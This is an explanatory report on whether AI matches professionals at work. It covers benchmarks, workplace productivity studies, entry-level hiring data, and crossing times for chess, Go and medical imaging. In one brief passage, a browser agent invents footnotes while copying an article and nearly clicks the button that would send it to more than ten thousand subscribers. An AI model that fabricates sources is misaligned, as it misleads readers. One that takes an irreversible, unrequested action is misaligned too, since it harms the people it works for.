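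Computer programs do most of the grading by comparing the AI's files with an expert's. On many assignments, the AI must meet a condition before it can earn any points. For example, if a machine tool following the AI's instructions would hit something it shouldn't, the AI gets zero, however accurate the rest of the work is. A "pass" requires full marks.

The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 24.0% of the public assignments. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0%. The results depended strongly on whether partly correct work counted.

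| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Average score | Full passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest group | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Middle group, covering all fields | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Hardest group | 11.2% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the assignment or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. The AI often wrote an improvised program when a professional would have used the field's standard software.

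Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the 147 public assignments on an updated leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current version, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with 45.9% of 122 assignments. Part of this rise comes from the change of assignments, because GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the earlier set and 42.6% of the current one. The same model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

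The four tests give very different impressions of AI's ability at office work.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT study | A manager would use the text without edits | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks, for models of late 2025 |
| GDPval | Graders rank the work at least as high as a professional's | Parity or better by February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Judges consider the whole project at least as good as a professional's | About 16% in July 2026 |
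| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | The files earn full marks | 45.9% in late 2026 |

The human standard explains only part of the spread in results. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with a paid professional, but AI reached parity on GDPval months before it reached 16% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index includes far more design, video and 3D work, and it requires a complete set of files that a client could use. A forecast that "AI matches professionals" therefore needs to specify the work as well as the professionals. None of the four tests compares AI with the best people in a field, so they provide evidence about the typical-worker threshold but little about the top-expert threshold.

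### Why parity on tasks didn't mean parity in jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out in February that AI's economic effects were still muted. If AI had matched professionals in 44 occupations by early 2026, one might expect those occupations to shrink soon afterwards. Epoch AI attributed the mismatch between test results and economic effects to the way researchers build tests. Tests have to be quick to run and grade, so researchers favour tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, while real work is often messier.

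Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate three of his own tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were very different from the real model's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.
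- ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, copied an article to the newsletter's website but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

The third task is tedious but easy for a person. A wrong click can publish an unfinished article, and GDPval has no equivalent of that mistake. Ho gave AI an even chance of doing the first task by late 2027, the second by around the end of 2028 and the third by mid-2028.

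Ho didn't expect to lose his job by then, because the work that AI can't do would take up more of his time. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before recording a podcast. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups. A prediction that treats a job as one task will therefore tend to be too early.

This argument is strong against predictions that whole jobs will disappear, but weaker against predictions of job losses. Suppose each of eight employees spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI can do as well as they can. If checking the AI's work takes each of them 5 hours, each saves 15 hours a week. The remaining work totals 200 hours, enough for five people. The employer could dismiss three of the eight even though AI couldn't do any of their jobs in full, unless demand grew or the remaining work was hard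 to share out.

Epoch AI's observation also came only months after OpenAI published GDPval. Even if the test had measured jobs perfectly, few employers would have had time to reorganize their work around models that had just reached parity. The muted effects of early 2026 are therefore consistent with either a flawed test or an ordinary lag in adoption.

Epoch AI's later tests address the first possibility more directly, because they don't depend on how quickly employers react. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave AI a larger set of the organization's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards they use for human work. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% on average. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newest,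 and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is one small research organization, so its tasks aren't representative of office work. But the results suggest that models well past parity on GDPval still fell short at real work.

Reliability may be part of the reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested models on deliberately easy questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% of single questions right, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four questions in a related group correctly. An employee does similar tasks hundreds of times a year, so an employer cares about how often a model gets a whole group right as well as how often it gets a single question right.

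On APEX-Agents, a harder test with tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, the best model scores 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review this test along with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on all three to go together with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for even high scores to imply that AI could take over an entire profession.

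In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He adds that his claim doesn't cover most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

### What exposure scores leave out

Many forecasts of AI's effect on occupations use "exposure scores" instead of test results. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. People and a language model scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could make at least twice as fast, the same measure used in the Upwork study. By this measure, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

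These figures are about AI helping workers, so they don't depend on AI matching anyone's performance. If half of an occupation's tasks are exposed, all tasks take equally long and AI halves the time for the exposed ones, people still have to work 75% of the original hours. A score of 50% doesn't mean AI can replace half the workers.

In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe several other limits of the 2023 scores. The scores reflect what GPT-4 could do and use American job descriptions. They also treat a job as a list of separate tasks, which leaves out judgement, trust, working relationships and knowledge that workers can't easily put into words. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their own analysis would be largely invalid if lists of tasks don't represent most work well.

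The scores also depend on the judge. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, who applied the same rules with three newer models as judges and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores varied most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who found that no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well. A combination of five sets of scores did better but explained only about 30% of the differences between occupations.

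When used to forecast displacement, the scores also fail to distinguish a worker who uses AI from a customer who uses AI instead of the worker. A translator who finishes a contract in half the time and a hotel that translates its own website for free both count as exposure, although the translator can take on more work in the first case and loses the job in the second.

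## Customer support, programming and adoption across firms

A company that gives AI to its staff can use the time saved to serve more customers, hire fewer people or move the work to lower-paid employees. Customer support and programming are the best-documented cases, because companies record every chat their support agents resolve and every change their programmers make.

### Support agents

The best-known study of AI in a workplace is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work*, which first appeared in 2023. It covered 5,179 agents who answered technical questions by chat. They got an assistant from the GPT-3 generation at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost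 nothing.

The assistant's developers trained it on earlier chats and marked which ones came from top agents. During a chat it suggested replies and technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its suggestions therefore gave newcomers something close to what the best agents would have written, but resembled what those agents already wrote. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, describes the earlier results as consistent with this explanation. It also reports signs that AI can disrupt how top agents work.

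An assistant like this can reduce the need for staff even if it can't handle any chats without an agent. If the number of chats stays the same, a 14% productivity gain means the company needs about 12% fewer agent hours. The company also has less reason to pay extra for experience, and Brookings suggested the same about clients on Upwork.

### Consultants and patent lawyers

AI can also help people do work outside their own field. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave data science problems to 573 management consultants at BCG, most of whom had no coding experience. Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. GPT-4 couldn't solve any of the tasks alone. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.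 BCG's data scientists did the same tasks without AI as a benchmark.

The consultants with ChatGPT beat those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. As a group, they still fell short of the data scientists. Those who already had some coding skills matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but remained far behind on prediction. So a generalist with a chatbot could sometimes do specialist work that neither could do alone. A forecast that compares the chatbot alone with the specialist would leave out competition from generalists who use chatbots.

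The consultants' new abilities depended on ChatGPT. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than the other group. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which matters because employers need people who can tell when it is wrong. Only 487 consultants handed in work, so differences in who dropped out may have affected the results.

In the support study, agents who had used the assistant stayed somewhat faster during outages, which suggests they had learned from it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* that David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, found a less even pattern among patent lawyers. Autor and six Google employees studied 133 lawyers at 11 firms for three months and gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of them an AI drafting assistant. Patent attorneys graded the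 drafts without knowing who had used AI.

After 90 days, access to the assistant had raised the lawyers' drafting scores by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average draft to about the 65th percentile. When the researchers then tested the lawyers' judgment without the tool, only those with at least seven years' experience had improved on average. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work got better at it themselves.

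Google ran and paid for this study of its own tool, though the result for junior lawyers was not favorable. The result may differ from customer support because an agent can memorize a good reply, while a patent lawyer has to understand why one wording protects an invention better than another. If Autor is right, firms that rely on juniors with AI could end up with too few experienced people to check the AI's work.

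### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double its engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of "pull requests", or proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

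The increase took ten months, even though the company did not limit spending on AI tools. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing, though this difference may partly reflect more productive people choosing to use AI more.

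AI probably caused only part of the doubling. When He and colleagues controlled for changes that affected all developers in the same month, they estimated a gain of 46%. Two methods that compared AI users only with developers who hadn't started using it yet gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

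The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share that developers later reversed stayed flat. Unlike in customer support, beginners didn't gain more than experts. Adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers and by 38–42% for the more senior ranks, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers, who had written little code before, gained 86%. The age of the code mattered more than the programmer's rank, with output rising by 44% in projects started since 2022 but only by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

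The extra code about doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, because pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written human comments fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, grew from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending came to about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the July figure. It was still small compared with a programmer's pay, so the main constraint was probably reviewers' time rather than the price of AI.

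### More code, slightly more software

A pull request is an intermediate step, and customers benefit only when the company releases the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

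| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Between the two, people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide when the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with a standard formula for combining inputs that can't easily replace each other. If the work that arrives from the previous stage (*X*) and the human effort at this stage (*H*) matter equally, their estimates imply that output is

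*Y* = ((*X*<sup>−3</sup> + *H*<sup>−3</sup>) / 2)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. If AI doubles *X* and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI makes *X* unlimited, output rises by only 26%. As in the growth model that Barak uses, the human steps limit the gain, so even an AI that codes better than any person would raise output only a little more than an adequate one would.

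The automated reviews at He and colleagues' company suggest that this constraint can loosen. How good those reviews were is unclear, because the rate of reversed changes is a crude measure that would miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

Demirer and colleagues also found a constraint outside the companies. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of apps in their first three months did not. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Much of the added code had not become something people use, perhaps because the extra apps were poor or because people had not found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have been more valuable.

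### Fewer jobs for beginners

Neither programming study measured employment. The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which handles payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The August 2026 version covers January 2021 to June 2026 and follows the same firms throughout. It divides occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

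Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 workers at the start, the exposed jobs now had 89 instead of the 110 they would have had with the same growth, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

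Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost their jobs less often than before. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. A count of layoffs would miss this displacement because it happens through jobs that employers never create.

Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over, but employment held steady or grew where they mainly worked with the model, especially for experienced workers.

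Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from books, more easily than "tacit" knowledge, which comes with practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. A company deciding whether to fill a vacancy compares AI with the person it would hire next, who is often a beginner and less capable than the typical worker. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, entry-level jobs could start to disappear before AI matches the median person in an occupation, so neither the typical worker nor the top expert is quite the right comparison.

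### Interest rates, earlier trends and other datasets

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, argue that AI can't explain the early decline. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The US central bank had just started to raise interest rates sharply, which makes companies more cautious about hiring.

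Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general slowdown in hiring would look like a problem specific to young people. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, if nobody is hired for a year and nobody leaves early, the group aged 22 to 25 loses its oldest members and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with a general slowdown, advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

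The ageing argument is a good reason not to treat the gap between young and old workers as proof that employers replaced juniors in particular. But it doesn't explain why hiring weakened more in exposed occupations, and interest rates only partly explain this. Exposed jobs are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs, which include construction. After adjusting for that sensitivity, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs was still about 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. This gap also kept growing after rates peaked.

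The objection about timing is stronger. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that once they control for changes that affect a whole firm, a significant decline appears only in 2024. They think other causes at least partly explain the earlier fall. Estimates with these controls have since become more sensitive to how the researchers prepare the data.

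Trends from before ChatGPT also make AI's effect harder to judge. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, so a simple return to normal wouldn't explain the whole fall.

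Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left young graduates less prepared for work. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates lowers the estimate from 18 points to 9, and the lower estimate is only weakly significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because formal education teaches the codified knowledge that AI replaces. The data can't separate the two explanations.

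The size of the effect also depends on the dataset.

- In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, and could have been zero. The payroll data showed 13 points over the same period. The two agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagreed mainly about education, health and public administration.
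- Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper, used government employment records. Early-career employment in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.
- Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and checked their answers against official records, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. They found that AI had no effect on earnings or hours. Employment of young workers did fall in Denmark, but Iscenko and Curto Millet note that the Danish analysis did not attribute this to AI.

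There is therefore good evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen in US office jobs exposed to AI, but the cause of the fall and its size across the economy are uncertain. Its effect on total employment has been small so far. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* also finds a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and infers a slight effect on overall unemployment.

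### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of business adoption in 2026 range from a quarter of firms to almost nine in ten, because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of businesses whether they used AI for anything in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% of all US businesses had done so in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Adoption was much higher among large firms, according to figures in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Earlier Census figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025.

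*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains two of the higher figures. Ramp, a business payments company, counts the firms in its own data that paid for an AI product during the month. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of whom worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia.

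| Source | What counts as adoption | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, all US firms | Any use in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, firms with 250 or more employees | Any use in the last two weeks | 40.7% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Paying for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Active use of AI, according to executives | 69% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one part of the organization | Nearly 90% |

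The Census figure is the best guide to AI use in the ordinary American business. But most US businesses are small, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher than the share of businesses that use it.

More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. If each of those hours replaced two hours of ordinary work, the average saving would be 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

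None of these surveys measures how often firms hand whole tasks to AI, which matters most for displacement. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, though people still reviewed two-thirds of all pull requests. That company was unusually keen on AI and works in the field where AI tools are most advanced, so few others are likely to have delegated as much to AI.

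Most firms report that AI has had no effect on jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census question about the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

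### Are job losses late, or not coming?

Test results had moved much further by then. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) reports that graders in March 2026 rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's in 83% of GDPval comparisons. Tawil sorts the explanations and forecasts into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much office work within about ten years. The "patient" expect gradual change over several decades. The "excited" think AI will create more opportunities for people than it removes.

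The patient camp blames the delay on unreliable models and the difficulty of reorganizing companies. Results from He and colleagues support the second point, since even a company with unlimited access to AI needed ten months to double its pull requests. Employers that avoid layoffs also tend to shrink slowly. If a company needs 30% fewer people and 15% of its staff leave each year, it will take more than two years to shrink that much even if it hires nobody, and almost five if it replaces half of those who leave. During that time, many managers might truthfully say that nobody had lost a job because of AI.

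Job losses may also never follow, even if AI keeps improving. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that the same person usually has to do a job's different tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads scans, checks them against the patient's history and takes responsibility for the report. If an employer can't separate the automated task from the rest, it still needs the worker. The excited camp also expects higher demand and new tasks to create work.

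The alarmed camp can reply that an employer may cut jobs without fully automating any of them, as in the earlier example of eight office workers. Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee who oversees them. The alarmed camp also expects that competition from new companies that organize their work around AI from the start could force older ones to adapt faster than they would like.

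If job losses are only delayed, the gap in exposed occupations should keep widening as more firms adopt AI, and should eventually reach experienced workers. If the structure of jobs prevents losses, the gap should level off even as AI keeps improving. Up to June 2026, the gap was still widening for young workers but had not spread to experienced ones. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen furthest in the states that use Claude most. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

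## Chess, medical diagnosis and mathematics

Little of the evidence on office work compares AI with the best people in a job. Chess, medical imaging and mathematics allow that comparison because machines in those fields have reached or passed expert level. These fields show how long machines took to go from matching ordinary people to matching the best, and what happened to the people they overtook.

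The longer machines take to cross the range of human ability, the further apart in time the typical-worker and top-expert thresholds are. If the crossing takes a few months, the two thresholds give almost the same date, but if it takes 30 years, a forecaster who picks the wrong threshold could be off by decades.

### How long the climb took

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has estimated crossing times for several skills. The start and end points differ by skill.

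| Skill | Start | End | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Human beginner (1957) | Higher rating than any human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Human beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Someone who has just learned the game (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 20 years |
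| ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 years |

The chess dates rely on Elo ratings. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a human beginner a rating of about 800. A program from 1957, probably the first that could play a complete game, had about the same rating. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore chose 2006 as the end date for crossing the human range, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's record of 2851. The start date is less certain, because the early ratings come from a chart without sources.

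Beginners are the wrong starting point for a forecast about jobs. The same page lists the average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200. In the yearly computer ratings used in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading program had 1631 points in 1984, and a program passed the best humans in 2005. Programs therefore took at least 21 years to get from the average player to the top, gaining about 58 points a year. At a steady pace, they would have needed roughly 11 years to get from 2200 to Kasparov's record. This rough estimate of the gap between the two thresholds in chess is much shorter than 49 years.

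Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, also had to judge a program by one match. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, odds of about 8 to 1. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half of its games against him.

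The StarCraft figure does not extend to the best human player. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) used a 5–0 win by DeepMind's program AlphaStar over a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than human hands can. A year after that win, AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune's *artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game starcraft 2* (2019), though in a game with a million players, 2,000 people could still have been better.

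AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, where the human comparison is also the weakest. The task is to identify what a photograph shows within five guesses. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, including the researchers, tried it without training, and their median score was 81%, or 19% errors. The "trained" standard was one person who had studied the categories and made 5.1% errors. People don't compete at labelling photographs, so nobody knows how well a top expert could do. One neural network reached 15.3% errors in 2012, and another reached about 4.5% in 2015.

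Computer vision also took more than 14 years to match an untrained person, whereas chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all. This is probably because an untrained adult has been recognizing objects since infancy but has hardly practised chess. Beginner level is therefore much closer to the human limit in object recognition than in chess.

### How wide is the human range?

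Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They imagine a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends. Yudkowsky puts the two almost side by side on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar comparison.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out the reasoning. A chimpanzee is far from a mouse when measured by evolutionary work, number of neurons or brain structure, while an average person is very close to Einstein. If AI moves up this scale at a roughly steady pace, it should pass through the human range very quickly, with hardly any period in which machines could do ordinary jobs but not outdo the best scientists.

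The times AI took to cross the human range in games suggest that the range of human ability is not narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also disputes that the range is narrow, and notes that no single measure works well for comparing minds across species. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that the range of ability must therefore be narrow.

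One explanation is "mutational load", the small genetic faults that everyone carries. Two radios can be identical except for a loose wire that stops one from playing, but an engineer can't judge from that wire how hard it is to design a radio. Similarly, if people differ mainly in how many faults they carry, the small physical difference between an average brain and Einstein's is a poor guide to the work needed to build a machine that matches either. Slate Star Codex found the historical data convincing and treated this as one possible way to reconcile them with Yudkowsky's argument.

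A related objection is that the median practitioner of many skills is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. Chess ratings support this. The average player is rated 700 points above a beginner but 1,382 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest rating ever recorded. By the formula above, a beginner should score about 1.7 points in 100 games against the average player, who should score about one point in 2,850 games against Carlsen.

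Some examples used to show a wide range of human ability are weaker. Most people could never have discovered general relativity or solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but such tasks are famous because they lie at the limit of human ability, so they would look impossible for the median person even if the range were narrow. In chess, most people never study the game seriously, so much of the gap between them and Carlsen comes from his thousands of hours of practice, in addition to talent. People paid to do a job have usually trained for it, so they should be nearer the top than the average adult.

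The two sides also partly measure different things. Yudkowsky compares general intelligence across species, while AI Impacts counts the years researchers needed to improve machines at one skill. That time depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range, so even a narrow range can take decades to cross. The crossing time is more useful to a forecaster, but only if the pace of past research is a guide to the future.

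### Why the old times may not apply to general models

Progress in mathematics suggests that the pace has changed. Morris and colleagues rated chatbots "Emerging" in mathematics only about three years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Because the rating was a judgement and a human guided the proof, the three years aren't a measurement in the way that the 49 years for chess are. But the difference is too large to be explained by definitions alone.

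Part of the explanation may be how general models learn. Early chess programmers had to work out what made a position good and then code it. A language model trains on huge amounts of text, including textbooks and papers by experts, so its developers don't need to start again for each field. Companies also spend far more on these models than anyone spent on chess programs, and an improvement to a model can raise its performance in many fields at once.

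Progress is not fast in every field. Translation software, for example, spent well over a decade below the level of the typical professional. A computer can tell at once whether a game is won or a formal proof is valid, so a model can practise on millions of attempts without waiting for a person to grade them. Most other work, such as writing a novel or planning a business strategy, has no such check.

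Unlike a chess program, general models are so uneven across tasks that they don't enter or leave the human range on a single date. Williams describes a possible world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines the common assumption that all intelligences can be ranked along one line, with humans as an important benchmark. Talk of intelligence growing exponentially relies on such a ranking, because an exponential curve plots a single quantity.

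### Chess after the engines

Anyone with a phone can now get better chess moves than the world champion's. This has not destroyed professional chess, which should have been the first occupation to go if superhuman performance were enough. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes a boom in chess. More people play than ever before, young players and particularly young women have joined in large numbers, and the world championship has a bigger audience both in the hall and online.

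Chess spectators pay to watch two people compete under pressure, where either may blunder, a title is at stake, and the rivalry may go back years. Two engines play better chess but don't offer that human contest. The players are part of what spectators pay for, so a stronger machine is not a substitute. Organizers also protect this market by banning engine help during games.

Chess players train with engines. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analyse 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argue that AI has improved human play rather than replaced it. Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero a "hero", and AI Impacts thinks the record human rating is probably higher than it would have been without machines to learn from.

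People have probably lost chess work where the customer only wants to know the best moves. An amateur who once needed a strong player to find the mistakes in a game can now use a free program. A coach can still explain the mistakes, plan the student's training and keep the student interested. Chess shows that an occupation can survive machines that outplay everyone in it, but this applies only to work whose buyers care who does it, and a shop that needs a description of a garden chair does not care.

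### Eye scans and the two kinds of error

Patients mostly want the right diagnosis, so medicine is a harder test for human experts than chess. Even in medicine, whether AI is "better than a doctor" can depend on which mistakes matter more. For example, doctors use photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

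Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* collects both figures for 14 eye specialists and several algorithms. The last two columns below apply these figures to an imaginary group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average eye specialist | 82% | 95% | 18 | 45 |
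| First algorithm, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 12 | 149 |
| An algorithm from 2013 | 97% | 59% | 3 | 369 |
| Google's algorithm, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 2–3 | 59 |

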